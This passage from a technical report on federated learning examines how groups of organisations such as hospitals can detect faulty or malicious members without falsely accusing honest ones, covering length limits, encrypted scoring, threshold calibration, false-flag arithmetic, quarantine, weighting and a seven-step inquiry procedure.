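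The limit can be 1.5 times the median of the lengths that members report, but the coordinator then also learns the length of every update. If all four hospitals are honest, the median is 0.11 and the limit is 0.165. The Swiss hospital would have to shorten its update from 0.20 to 0.165, which slightly reduces its influence but avoids an accusation. If Long Beach's update is −2.00, the median rises to 0.16 and the limit to 0.24. Long Beach must then shorten its update to −0.24 or fail the check. With the shortened update, the equally weighted average is +0.045 instead of −0.395. The check does not catch a sign error that produces −0.08, because that update is within the limit.

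Lycklama and colleagues found that such limits stopped attackers from planting a backdoor in one round by making their updates 30 or 100 times larger. But an attacker that took part in every round could slowly plant a backdoor that affected rare inputs. The backdoor worked half the time after 75 rounds on handwritten digits and after 500 on CIFAR-10. Lycklama and colleagues consider this less of a concern in practice because a phone is rarely selected repeatedly, but organisations normally take part in every round. A stricter limit that blocked these attacks would also stop the model from learning rare cases, which a specialist hospital is there to contribute.

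In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), the proofs cover more than length: members prove that their models are close enough to a reference model in both direction and distance. The coordinator trains the reference on its own clean data, as in FLTrust, which creates the same risk for specialists. But each member receives the reference and the thresholds in advance, so an honest hospital can see that it will fail the check and contact the coordinator first. An attacker can use the same information to stay just inside the limits.

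The main drawback is computing time. For about 8,000 parameters, a member using *RoFL* needs 5.5 seconds to prove that each parameter is within bounds, and the proof is about 1 MB. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) describes a newer system in which a cheating member can only misreport its update within the permitted range. With about 16,000 parameters, its proofs take 15 seconds on a single processor core, and each member sends 660 KB. The CIFAR-10 model in the FedGT experiments has about 11 million parameters, so at the same speed each member would need almost three hours per round. Ma and colleagues designed *Armadillo* for small models and many phones. The tested version needs 512 members to help decrypt the total, so a few hospitals couldn't use it unchanged.

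### Scoring encrypted or noisy updates

*Homomorphic encryption* lets the coordinator calculate with encrypted numbers without reading them. In *multi-party computation*, several parties each hold a random-looking share of every number and calculate the result together. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) explains why robust scoring takes a lot of computation under both. A program that compares two hidden numbers must not reveal the answer through the steps it takes, so it always has to run as many steps as the worst case needs. Medians and Krum need many comparisons, while cosine similarity consists mostly of sums and products. ShieldFL, for example, calculates cosine similarity on encrypted updates.

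These methods hide the updates, but the scores still reveal some information. In one earlier system, the coordinator learns the distance between every pair of updates so that it can run Multi-Krum. Xhemrishi and colleagues say it isn't clear whether these distances leak further information. The distances would at least show that the Swiss hospital is the outsider. Encryption doesn't make the score fairer, and it makes a false accusation harder to investigate because the coordinator can't examine the update behind a bad score.

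Lesaignoux and colleagues instead let the coordinator see every update. It removes those with a low cosine similarity to the group and publishes a proof that it followed the rules. In their tests, the coordinator could produce the proofs, and others could check them, within minutes. Accuracy fell by less than 4% on average under attack. This would suit competitors that trust the coordinator to keep their updates confidential but not to score them honestly. However, to avoid helping attackers, the proof hides which members the coordinator excluded and how many. If the coordinator excluded an honest hospital's update, the hospital would find out only if the coordinator told it privately.

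A member can also hide details by adding random noise to its update. *Differential privacy* sets the amount of noise to guarantee a limit on what anyone can learn from the result. Pejó and colleagues note that enough noise would also hide the quality of a member's data, but would make the shared model much less useful.

Suppose each hospital adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. In a single round, the noise would hide both the Swiss hospital's distance of 0.09 from the median and a sign error at Long Beach, but an update of −2.00 would still stand out. The average of the four updates would have noise of 0.05, which is 40% of its honest value of 0.125. With 100 members, the noise in the average would be only 0.01. Averaging each hospital's updates over 25 rounds would reduce its noise to 0.02, enough to reveal both the sign error and the Swiss specialist.

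## Setting thresholds and counting false accusations

To flag members using any of these scores, the group must set a threshold for how bad a score has to be. A stricter threshold catches more abnormal members but also flags more honest ones. To choose one, the group needs to know how often each possible threshold would miss abnormal members and how often it would flag honest ones.

### Three rates

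The **detection rate** (recall) is the share of abnormal members that are flagged. The **share of correct flags** is also called precision. The **false-flag rate** is the share of honest members that are flagged.

A large share of flags can be wrong even when the false-flag rate is low. If a threshold flags all 10 abnormal members and 5 of the 90 honest ones, the false-flag rate is 5.6%, but a third of the flags are wrong.

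*MURIM* (Madabushi, Wasif and Cho, 2025) tests several thresholds on 100 simulated members, ten of which lie about their computing power or privacy settings. A member's reliability score depends on whether its speed fits the resources it reports and whether its contribution lies in the usual range. The coordinator removes members that score below the threshold. The table shows average results for census income data split unevenly between members, with rates calculated from the published counts.

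| Threshold | Honest members removed, of 90 | False-flag rate | Detection rate | Share of correct removals | Model accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0% | 86% | 100% | 56.3% |
| 0.15 | 1.6 | 1.8% | 97% | 86% | 49.0% |
| 0.20 | 5.1 | 5.7% | 100% | 66% | 46.9% |
| 0.25 | 7.6 | 8.4% | 100% | 57% | 63.1% |
| 0.30 | 10.0 | 11.1% | 100% | 50% | 58.9% |

Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 caught the last one or two dishonest members but also removed five honest ones. Raising it further removed only honest members.

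On evenly split data, the same mechanism made no mistakes at any threshold from 0.10 to 0.35. A group that tested it only on evenly split data would have no reason to avoid a threshold of 0.30, but at that threshold half of the removals on uneven data were wrong.

Model accuracy doesn't help with the choice either. It was highest at 0.25, where the coordinator removed nearly eight honest members. On the even data, accuracy varied between 67.7% and 74.9% even though the coordinator always removed the same number of liars and no honest members.

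### Calibrating on normal rounds

A group can instead start from the false-flag rate it is willing to accept. For a score where higher means more abnormal, calibration takes three steps:

1. Collect the scores from rounds in which every member behaved normally.
2. Set the threshold so that only the accepted share of these scores lies above it. For a false-flag rate of 5%, this is the 95th percentile.
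3. Fix the threshold, then count the flags in further normal rounds that played no part in setting it.

This method doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve, but it needs many scores. With 20 scores, the 95th percentile is roughly the highest one. A new score from a normal member will exceed it about 5% of the time on average, but there is a one in ten chance that the true false-flag rate is above 11%.

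A bigger problem is that the accepted rate is an average over all members. Suppose ten members each supply 20 scores, and one of them, an honest specialist, always scores higher than the rest. The specialist supplies 10% of the scores, so the 95th percentile is the median of the specialist's scores. A threshold set there flags the specialist in half of all rounds and never flags anyone else, yet the overall false-flag rate is 5%, as planned. In a group of four, the specialist would supply a quarter of the scores and be flagged in one round out of five.

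A dishonest member can exploit this by misbehaving during calibration. If it has the highest scores in a group of ten, the threshold will let half of its later bad updates through. The group therefore needs independent evidence that the calibration rounds are normal. For example, each hospital could check its labels and software before the first round.

The threshold also becomes less accurate when new data differ from the calibration data. Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is at the 95th percentile. If a new hospital's scores are on average one standard deviation higher, the threshold will flag it in 26% of rounds. If its average is normal but its scores have 1.5 times the normal standard deviation, as a small hospital's might, the threshold will flag it in 14% of rounds.

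The calibration analysis in *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) explicitly assumes that all honest members' errors follow one common distribution. The paper acknowledges that differences between members may violate this assumption.

Separate thresholds for each member would treat the specialist more fairly, but each would be estimated from fewer scores. *Deep Learning-based Assessment of the Relation Between the Third Molar and Mandibular* (2026) found a similar trade-off in models that read dental X-rays. A single threshold chosen on pooled data worked well for the centrally trained model but penalised many models that sites had trained alone, because their scores had different distributions. Separate thresholds were noisy at sites with little data.

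*Poison to Detect* (2025), which tries to detect when a shared model is overfitted to particular members, suggests two compromises. Members can divide their measurements by how much these varied in recent rounds, or members with similar data can pool their honest rounds and calibrate together. Pooling would help two general hospitals, but the Swiss specialist has no similar member to pool with.

### A calibrated threshold with ten organisations

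*Governance-Aware Federated Learning for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Janardhan, S and colleagues, 2026) tested a calibrated threshold on ten simulated organisations, all of which took part in all 25 rounds. The members trained a logistic regression model on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Each scenario ran with five random seeds, so ten honest members produced 1,250 updates per scenario.

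A round works as follows:

1. Each member sends its update with a signed report. The report contains a hash of the update, the version of the rules that the member followed and two figures about its model. One figure is a fairness score, which is 1 minus the gap between men and women in how often the model predicts a high income. The other measures how stable the model's ranking of important features is from round to round.
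2. A verifier checks the signature and the hash, then recalculates both figures on its own trusted data. If a reported figure is off by more than 0.0241, it treats the report as falsified.
3. The coordinator measures how far each update lies from the coordinate-wise median and converts the distance into a robust z-score.
4. An invalid or falsified report puts the member in quarantine for that round. A single anomaly flag only reduces its influence, but two in a row also lead to quarantine. A fairness gap above 0.10 reduces its influence.
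5. The coordinator updates each member's reputation with an exponential average (ρ = 0.7) and weights the remaining updates by reputation and record count.

The anomaly threshold was the 95th percentile of z-scores from calibration rounds with only honest members. The data was divided evenly in some rounds and unevenly in others. The threshold was a z-score of about 2.94, which 5% of the calibration scores exceeded. Only 0.16% would exceed it if the scores were normally distributed, so a coordinator that assumed a normal distribution would have expected about a thirtieth of the false flags that occurred during calibration.

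The mechanism detected every attacker. In one scenario, two members reversed their updates and made them three times as large. The threshold flagged all of these updates, and the attackers' average weight fell from 10% to 0.37%. That average is consistent with a weight of about 9% in the first round and zero in the other 24.

In another scenario, two members added 0.25 to both figures they reported, capped at 1. The verifier caught all 250 falsified reports. A version without recalculation caught none, because a signature proves who sent a figure but not that the figure is true. The full set of checks took 174 milliseconds per round, a delay organisations would hardly notice.

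The threshold flagged honest members more often when their data was uneven. When Janardhan and colleagues divided the records with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, it flagged 9.68% of honest updates (121 of 1,250). A threshold at the 95th percentile would be expected to flag about 5%. The rate was probably almost twice that because the calibration mixed rounds with even and uneven data. If half the calibration scores came from evenly divided data and almost none of those exceeded the threshold, then about 10% of the others must have exceeded it to make 5% overall. Hospitals whose data differ should therefore leave artificially even data out of their calibration.

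In the last round, there were 50 observations of honest members with uneven data (ten members in each of five runs). The mechanism quarantined 15 of them, four for persistent anomalies and eleven because their reports didn't match the verifier's figures. It reduced the influence of another 26 because of the fairness rule, so at most nine went unpenalised.

The eleven mismatches are particularly serious because the mechanism flagged honest members as liars. They probably arose because members calculated the figures on their own records while the verifier used its reference data, so an honest member with unusual records would get a different result. The tolerance also seems needlessly tight. The shared model's gap was about 0.175 when everyone was honest. A member with a similar gap could inflate its fairness score by at most that amount, from 0.825 to 1, which is seven times the tolerance.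 A tolerance several times wider would probably have caught the same liars, though it would also pass members that misstated their figures by less.

With evenly divided data, the mechanism penalised honest members in 99.76% of cases, mostly because their fairness gap exceeded the limit of 0.10. With uneven data, the figure was 76.32%. Raising the limit to 0.15 reduced these rates only to 98.80% and 74.64%, because the normal gap was above 0.15 too. Janardhan and colleagues had deliberately given some members biased data. All of these members exceeded 0.10, but so did nearly all the others, so the fairness rule could not distinguish them. A group may have good reasons to require a gap below 0.10, but if the shared model itself exceeds that limit, the group should change how it trains the model instead of penalising individual members.

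Catching the attackers didn't improve the model. Under the reversed updates, accuracy was 84.0% with the full mechanism and 84.1% with plain averaging. The attack was easy to detect but nearly harmless, so the experiment doesn't show how well the threshold would catch a more damaging one.

### From false flags to wrong accusations

A false-flag rate of 9.68% may sound tolerable. But if flags are independent, the chance that at least one of ten honest members gets a flag in a given round is

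1 − (1 − 0.0968)¹⁰ = 64%

Over 25 rounds, 92% of honest members would get at least one flag. Even in a group of four, a third of rounds would produce at least one false flag.

The share of correct flags also depends on how common abnormal members are. If π is the share of members that are abnormal, D the detection rate and F the false-flag rate, then

share of correct flags = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

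If one member in ten is abnormal, and the detector flags every abnormal member and 9.68% of normal ones, the share of flags that are correct is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0968) = 53%. If only 1% of members are abnormal, this share drops to 9%, so about ten out of eleven flags are wrong. In a group of ten, 1% could mean that one member has a fault in one round out of ten, which is probably more common among organisations under contract than a permanent attacker.

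| False-flag rate | Correct flags, 10% abnormal | Correct flags, 1% abnormal | Rounds with a false flag, ten honest members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.68% | 53% | 9% | 64% |
| 5% | 69% | 17% | 40% |
| 1% | 92% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 91% | 1% |

The table assumes that the threshold catches every abnormal member, so real figures would be lower.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) considers precision "less critical in practice when benign clients are the majority". That makes sense for model accuracy, because losing a few honest members does little harm when there are many. But the larger the honest majority, the larger the share of flags that fall on honest members. A group that has to telephone a hospital after each flag therefore needs precision most when nearly all its members are honest.

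A very low false-flag rate is also hard to prove. If a threshold flags none of n independent normal scores, the group can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. With ten members, the group needs 30 rounds without a flag (300 normal scores) to show that the rate is below 1%, and 300 such rounds to show that it is below 0.1%.

### Why a second flag may not help

Waiting for a second flag appears to prevent fewer false accusations than it would if flags were independent. Under independence, an honest member would get two flags in a row with a probability of 0.0968² = 0.9%, so about 0.5 of the 50 honest observations in the last round should have been in quarantine for persistent anomalies. Four were, which would happen by chance less than once in 500 tries.

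Four in 50 is 8%, not much less than the 9.68% flagged in an average round. If the last round was typical, about five in six of the members flagged in it had also been flagged in the round before. The sample is small, but the pattern is consistent with flags falling mainly on a few members whose data are always unusual. Requiring two flags in a row removes accidental flags but barely protects these members.

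The estimate of 64% also changes if the same members keep getting the false flags. In the extreme case, one of the ten members in each run would get all of them, about 24 in 25 rounds. The false-flag rate would still be 9.68%, but 97% of rounds would contain a false flag.

A larger experiment in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) shows this concentration directly. It tested a detector called FedMAST against six backdoor attacks. FedMAST compares each update with the others in the round and with a history of accepted updates, using 22 measurements such as length, direction and how the change is spread over the model's layers. The experiment simulated 100 members, ten of which trained in each of 200 rounds.

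FedMAST accepted at most 8% of malicious updates under any attack. It rejected 13.5% of honest updates overall, but 69.2% of those from five members. These five sent 6.5% of the honest updates but accounted for a third of the false rejections, which implies a false rejection rate of just under 10% for everyone else. Subramanian and colleagues picked out the five after seeing the results, which exaggerates any difference, but chance alone could not plausibly produce a gap this large.

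The false-flag rate also depended on the attack, ranging from 4% under one to 24% under another. A test with one kind of attacker is therefore a poor guide to how often honest members will be flagged under a different one.

It may be hard to predict which honest members will have their updates rejected. In a run with more unequal data (Dirichlet parameter 0.3), FedMAST rejected 83% of the updates from the five worst-affected members and 19% of those from the other members. The labels of those five were about as varied as the average, and their most common class made up 43% of their data, compared with 46% overall. A coordinator that looked only at label counts would not have found them. Accuracy fell only from 95.7% to 95.3%, so it would not have revealed the problem either. Subramanian and colleagues suggest calibrating separately for each member, which FedMAST does not yet do.

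### Which honest members a screen rejects

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, asked whether screening removes the honest members that the shared model serves worst. They used *q-fair learning*, which gives such members more influence. In the version they tested, each member multiplies its update by its loss. If two hospitals calculate the same change but one has a loss of 0.8 and the other 0.4, the first sends an update twice as large. The coordinator can't tell from the size alone whether the first hospital has patients the model handles poorly or is trying to dominate the result.

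Sun and colleagues compared three screens. H-nobs removes the longest updates. BOBA and their own method, FUSE, both use the fact that members with different shares of the same classes should send different mixtures of the same class updates. BOBA expects the shares in the mixture to add up to one, which is no longer true when members multiply their updates by their losses. FUSE drops this requirement and works in four steps:

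1. The coordinator trains on 20 trusted examples of each class to get a reference update for that class.
2. It finds the mixture of reference updates, with no negative amounts, that best matches each member's update.
3. It rejects members whose amounts add up to more than 2.5 times the median total.
4. It then rejects the updates that fit worst, until it has used up a fixed quota.

For example, suppose the references for two classes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A member's update of (0.5, 1.5) is an exact mixture of the two, with weights that total 2, so it fits perfectly even if the other members send updates closer to (1, 1). If the member reverses its update to (−0.5, −1.5), no mixture fits at all.

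Each round had ten honest updates and four malicious ones, with moderately unequal data. The table gives rejection rates averaged over seven attacks and five repetitions. "High-loss" refers to the 20% of honest updates with the highest loss.

| Dataset | H-nobs: high-loss honest | Malicious | BOBA: high-loss honest | Malicious | FUSE: high-loss honest | Malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
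| CIFAR-10 | 35% | 63% | 0.3% | 27% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Handwritten digits | 36% | 61% | 6% | 37% | 2% | 96% |
| Letters and digits | 24% | 66% | 0% | 14% | 0% | 99.8% |
| News articles | 22% | 69% | 0% | 30% | 10% | 86% |

H-nobs rejected between a fifth and a third of the updates from high-loss members, which q-fair learning is supposed to strengthen. Under the attack that was worst for these members, it rejected 70% to 92% of their updates. BOBA rarely rejected high-loss members, but it also let most malicious updates through. Either method could look good in a report that gave only the rejection rate for high-loss members or only the rate for malicious updates.

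FUSE did well on both counts except on news articles, where it missed every malicious update from one attack that stays within the normal spread of updates. Because FUSE always rejects four updates, it rejected four honest ones instead, including 68% of the high-loss ones. Any screen with a fixed quota rejects an honest member's update for each attacker it misses.

The quota matters even more when nobody attacks. Sun and colleagues ran FUSE with ten honest updates per round and kept the quota at four, so it rejected 40% of honest updates. Accuracy changed by less than three points on the three datasets and rose slightly on one, but the influence of high-loss members fell by 21% to 47%.

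They also tried setting the threshold each round at the median plus three times the MAD. With no attackers, this rejected only 2.8% to 5.7% of honest updates. But under attack, it caught 71% to 79% of malicious updates, compared with 88% to 97% for the quota.

Whether a quota or a threshold is better depends on how common abnormal members are. If 1% of updates are abnormal and a quota rejects four in ten, at most 2.5% of the rejected updates can be abnormal. With a threshold that catches 75% of abnormal updates and flags 4% of honest ones, about 16% of the flagged updates would be abnormal. Most flags would still be wrong, but far fewer honest members would be flagged. Organisations under contract should therefore prefer a rule that doesn't have to flag anyone, and accept that it will miss more attacks.

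FUSE relies on each class looking similar at every member, but it tolerated some differences. When members' images varied in lighting, rotation or corruption, much as scans vary between hospitals with different scanners, it rejected only 1.4% to 2.0% of honest updates. Increasing the trusted data from 5 to 50 examples per class reduced the rate from 3.2% to 0.9%. However, the quota in these tests seems to have matched the number of attackers, as in the main experiments. The low rates therefore show that FUSE ranked attackers as more suspicious than honest members, but not how many honest updates it would reject in a normal round.

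### An acceptance test

Before a group lets a mechanism reduce any member's influence, it can test the mechanism on its own members. The members should agree in advance on a pass mark, such as no honest member being flagged in more than 5% of rounds.

The real divisions between members are a better basis for testing a threshold than a Dirichlet split. The heart-disease group could calibrate the threshold on three hospitals, count how often it flags the fourth, and repeat this with each hospital in turn. If the Swiss hospital is flagged in most rounds when left out of the calibration, the next specialist to join will probably be flagged in most rounds too.

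In a test run where every member is honest, any flag is a false accusation. These can occur whether the detector sees every member's update or uses group testing. FedGT, which uses group testing, removed honest members when no attacker was present. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* reports that its screen rejected about 10% of honest updates in an attack-free run.

*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) describes a similar check for water systems. Before training begins, the check tests whether sensor readings obey physical rules learned from normal operation. It rejected none of the 200 random batches of 1,000 honest readings drawn from each record. If the batches were independent, this would show that the false-rejection rate is below about 1.5%. Batches from the same record are not fully independent, so the real limit is less certain.

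The group should report a false accusation rate for each member, because an average of 5% could hide one hospital at 20% and three at zero. To be 95% confident that a hospital's rate is below 5%, the group needs about 60 normal rounds without a flag for that hospital. Rounds within one training run resemble each other, so the group should spread these rounds over several runs. It should also count how often flags come in a row, because repeated flags lead to quarantine.

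**Tests should cover several kinds of fault, including mild ones.** They should include at least wrong labels, a reversed sign, noise, free-riding, a backdoor and false reports. Each hospital should take a turn as the faulty one. Each of these runs should be matched with one that leaves that hospital out, as in Malkani's audit, to separate the harm the hospital does from the effect of losing its data.

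Most experiments corrupt all of a bad member's data, but a real fault may affect only some of its records. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested FLTrust on ten members, with most of each malicious member's data left clean. Honest members had average trust scores of 0.38 to 0.43 and malicious ones 0.16 to 0.29, and FLTrust never reduced any member's score to zero. When half of the members flipped some of their labels, those members still had 40% of the total trust. A threshold of 0.33 would separate these averages, but scores in individual rounds may overlap, and a specialist could well score below 0.33.

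Testing should include a faulty member that adapts, played by a tester who knows the rules and thresholds and tries to cause harm without being flagged. Sun and colleagues did this with FUSE by building harmful updates out of plausible mixtures. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 ended at 66%, compared with 82% without an attack.

For images, FUSE examines only the last layer of the model, so Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker that sent normal values there and harmful ones in every other layer. Training collapsed on all three image datasets. On the two with reported rejection rates, FUSE rejected 29% and 37% of the malicious updates and 28% and 25% of the honest ones. On the first dataset, an honest update was therefore almost as likely to be rejected as a malicious one, and the group would have accused honest members without stopping the attack.

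## What to do about a member with a low score

Even a well-tested threshold will flag some honest members, so the group needs responses that do little damage when a flag is wrong. The coordinator can down-weight a member, reject a single update, quarantine the member while somebody investigates, or exclude it.

The table uses the four heart-disease hospitals to show how much protection each response gives within one round. It lists the average update, weighted by record counts, in two situations. In the first, Long Beach sends −2.00 and the coordinator acts against it. In the second, every hospital is honest and the coordinator wrongly acts against the Swiss hospital.

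| Response | Long Beach faulty | Switzerland wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.256 | +0.110 |
| Half its normal weight | −0.088 | +0.107 |
| A tenth of its normal weight | +0.072 | +0.104 |
| Update rejected | +0.116 | +0.104 |

Halving Long Beach's weight still leaves the parameter moving in the wrong direction. Down-weighting works better against mild faults, or when the coordinator first limits the length of every update. In *FLARE*, Younesi and colleagues base this limit on the median length. If the limit were the median, Long Beach's update would shrink to −0.16, and halving its weight would then give an average of +0.087. However, *FLARE* multiplies reputation by record count, so a member with a tenth of the normal reputation could regain full influence by claiming ten times as many records.

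Wrongly flagging the Swiss hospital barely changes the group's average in one round, but the hospital loses more influence the longer its weight stays reduced. Halving its weight for 25 rounds reduces its influence as much as rejecting 12 or 13 of its updates, and the hospital may never find out. The coordinator should therefore tell members when it reduces their weight.

| Response | Harm it prevents | Harm to an honest member |
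| --- | --- | --- |
| Down-weighting | Small, persistent errors | Less influence, perhaps for years and without its knowledge |
| Rejecting one update | All harm from that update | One round's work, and any payment for it |
| Quarantine | Repeated harm during an inquiry | No influence for now, and suspicion if others find out |
| Exclusion | All future harm from that member | Its place in the group, its reputation and possibly the model |

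Exclusion can also hurt everyone else, since losing an honest Cleveland cost the other hospitals up to 19 points of accuracy in Malkani's audit.

The group can refuse a low-scoring member's updates and still send it the model. *A Taxonomy and Resolution Strategy for Client-Level Disagreements in Federated Learning* (Rosendal and Oprescu, 2026) distinguishes this from full exclusion, in which the member also stops receiving the model. A quarantined hospital can therefore keep receiving the model, so that its patients don't suffer while the group investigates. Suspected free-riders are an exception, because they want the model itself.

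Sometimes only part of the group distrusts a member. If Cleveland refuses the Swiss hospital's updates but Hungary accepts them, Hungary's next update starts from a model that includes the Swiss contribution, so the Swiss influence reaches Cleveland one round late. Rosendal and Oprescu prevent this by training separate models, which they call tracks. One track would combine Cleveland, Hungary and Long Beach, and another would combine all four hospitals. This would take seven training runs per round instead of four. The server's extra work took less than a millisecond per round in their tests, so the members do nearly all the extra computation. A group could also run two tracks during an inquiry and keep whichever model turns out to be the right one.

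Quarantine should have an end date, because otherwise a delayed inquiry becomes an exclusion. *FairEquityFL* (Islam and colleagues, 2025) temporarily suspends suspicious members of a vehicle network and accepts less equal participation in return for better performance and security. *DROP* (2025) adds a fixed penalty for each flag and is designed so that a few false flags don't permanently exclude an honest member. The penalty can't fall below zero, so an attacker can't store up credit for later.

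### Weighting compared with rejection

Shrestha and Joshi's October 2026 paper, *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, tests whether a coordinator needs to reject updates at all. They divided 59,000 images of handwritten digits among 50 simulated members. Ten members trained in each of 100 rounds. A fifth of the members were attackers that labelled every digit as the next one up, and 9 as 0. The coordinator kept another 1,000 images to test updates.

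They compared five methods using the same data splits, attackers and schedules. The baselines were plain averaging and a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest tenth of the values. The other three methods use scores. Round-score weighting gives more weight to updates that improve test accuracy more than the others in that round. Trust weighting weights each update by a score that combines its effect on test accuracy (40%), its direction and length (30%), consistency (20%) and recent participation (10%). Screening rejects updates whose effect on accuracy has a robust z-score below −3.5, or whose score for direction and length is below 0.55, and then takes a trimmed mean of the rest, weighted by trust.

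The table gives final accuracy averaged over five repetitions, followed by the share of updates that screening rejected. A lower α means more unequal data.

| | No attack, α = 0.5 | Attack, α = 0.5 | Attack, α = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 98.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 98.5% | 77.5% | 89.4% |
| Round-score weighting | – | 98.4% | 96.5% |
| Trust weighting | 98.5% | 98.4% | 96.4% |
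| Screening | 98.5% | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| Malicious updates rejected | – | 95.8% | 88.6% |
| Honest updates rejected | 10.1% | 9.7% | 23.1% |

Both weighting methods accepted every malicious update and still kept accuracy near 98.4% at α = 0.5. Screening was no more accurate there, and at α = 0.1 it cost about 1.2 points. (The figures for plain averaging are unreliable, because under attack at α = 0.5 its accuracy varied between repetitions with a standard deviation of 33 points.)

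Weighting probably worked because the attackers had almost no weight. In the screening runs at α = 0.5, honest members' trust settled near 0.48 and attackers' trust fell to about 0.03. If weighting alone produced a similar gap, two attackers in a round of ten would have 1.5% of the weight instead of 20%. *Federated Art Chase* reports similar results with FLTrust's weighting. The attacks almost never succeeded until all ten members were malicious, and without attackers the model was as accurate as under plain averaging.

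At α = 0.1, an average round contained eight honest updates and two malicious ones. Screening rejected about 1.8 of each, so about half of the rejected updates were honest. The rule on direction may be partly responsible, because an update at right angles to the median scores at most 0.5 and the coordinator rejects it even if it improves the model.

The trust scores separated members much better than the screen separated single updates. At the end of training with α = 0.1, the share of attackers below the best trust threshold was 96 points higher than the share of honest members below it. The screen's gap was 65 points (88.6% against 23.1%). Nobody would know the best threshold in advance, but the result favours basing a suspension on a member's record instead of a single round.

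### When a group still needs rejection

Shrestha and Joshi argue that rejecting updates matters when acceptance brings rewards, credit or eligibility for something. Suppose their simulated group paid a fixed fee for each accepted update. Over 100 rounds, it would receive about 800 honest updates and 200 malicious ones. With weighting alone, it would pay for all 200 malicious updates. With screening at α = 0.5, it would pay for 8 malicious updates and refuse 78 honest ones. At α = 0.1, it would pay for 23 malicious updates and refuse 185 honest ones.

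The group could avoid many of these refusals by paying members in proportion to their weight. A licence or a place on a list of authors is harder to divide, so the group may need to make a yes-or-no decision about those. It also needs to reject updates that are harmful even at low weight, and updates trained on data that a member had no right to use, since any weight above zero would still include them.

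This experiment is weak evidence for a group of four or six hospitals. Classifying digits is an easy task, and an attack that shifts every label is easy to notice. The coordinator had 1,000 test images, nearly as many as the 1,180 images the average member held, and few hospital groups have a neutral test set that large relative to their members' data. Shrestha and Joshi also did not test other thresholds.

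The screen can also reject useful updates when the group is small. Suppose three hospitals' updates raise test accuracy by 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points, and a specialist's raises it by 0.5. Because the other three happen to agree closely, the specialist's robust z-score is −3.7, and the coordinator would reject an update that improved the model.

### A faulty site in a real federation

*Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes a federation that trained a model to outline brain tumours, using data from 6,314 patients at 71 sites. The federation had to deal with a faulty member, Site 48, which contributed 46 patients and had outlined some tumours wrongly.

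The organisers monitored the shared model's scores by hand. During training, they could find and correct only faults that clearly lowered the overall score. They found the problem at Site 48 after training, when they looked for sites where the model scored unusually low on the site's own test data. A small sample of data that Site 48 had shared contained similar errors.

The model kept improving throughout, and Pati and colleagues suspect that Site 48 was too small to do much damage. They don't know how much better the model would have been without its data. They treat the matter as a data-quality problem and report no penalty for the site.

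A site whose patients are unusual but correctly labelled can get an equally low score. Pati and colleagues would have liked automatic alerts that prompt a site to examine the cases where the model fails. They suggest running these alerts on the site's own computers, to limit what others learn about its data. They also tried to prevent faults by giving sites detailed instructions for preparing and labelling scans. In a later survey, 96% of the sites considered these instructions essential.

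### An inquiry in seven steps

An inquiry should start with the cheapest and least accusing explanations:

1. **Preserve the evidence.** The coordinator saves the flagged update, the model it started from, the score, the threshold and the software versions. Stricker and Peregrina Pérez (2025), in *FL-APU*, propose a system for groups of companies that tracks training and governance decisions, which would provide much of this record. Under secure aggregation, the member has to save its own update.
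2. **Check software and data formats.** The member compares its program versions, units, image sizes and label codes with the group's specification.
3. **Let the member test its own data.** The coordinator says which figures it needs, and the member calculates them locally and sends only summaries.
4. **Get a second judgement.** Somebody else assesses the update with a different signal, preferably on data that resemble the member's.
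5. **Decide.** The people responsible record whether they found a fault, unusual but valid data, or misconduct, and give their reasons.
6. **Allow an appeal.** People who took no part in the decision review it.
7. **Restore the reputation.** If the member was right, the coordinator recalculates its reputation without the false scores. Otherwise the member would have to earn it back, which can take 19 normal rounds after a single false zero.

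A hospital can show that its labels are sound without sharing patients' images. *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer* (Tölle, Garthe and colleagues, 2025) used 8,104 heart scans at eight German hospitals. It compared the relative positions of anatomical landmarks at each hospital, which can reveal outliers without disclosing patient information. For example, if one hospital had swapped the labels for the left and right coronary arteries, its points would appear on the wrong sides.

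Tölle and colleagues also had every annotator label samples from the same public dataset. A flagged hospital could label those samples too. If its labels match everyone else's, its labelling conventions are probably not the cause of its low score.

### A hospital with a new scanner

Suppose six hospitals train a model to outline tumours, and the coordinator flags any member whose reputation falls below 0.60. Hospital D's round scores average 0.74 until it replaces its scanner, then drop to 0.40. If reputation is an exponential average of round scores with ρ = 0.9, D's reputation falls below 0.60 in the sixth round after the change.

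The coordinator quarantines D but keeps sending it the model, and saves the evidence from the last seven rounds. D reports that it started using the new scanner just before its scores fell. Its engineers find that the scanner stores slice thickness in a different field. The preparation program can't find the value, so it assumes 1 mm for slices that are 3 mm thick.

D corrects the error and tests the shared model on 50 old scans and 50 new ones, all labelled by the same radiologists. It reports the overlap between the model's outlines and the radiologists' on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap is 0.80 on the old scans. On the new scans, it was 0.55 before the correction and is 0.72 after it.

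The thickness error explains most of the drop. To check whether labelling errors explain the rest, a radiologist from another hospital visits D and outlines 20 of the new scans without seeing D's labels. The two sets of outlines agree as closely as those of two experts usually do, so the rest of the drop probably comes from how the new images look, which the model needs to learn.

The group concludes that D made an honest mistake and has valid but unusual data. It removes the six rounds of faulty updates, readmits D and restores its reputation to 0.74. D can still appeal, for example if the group withheld payments while D was in quarantine.

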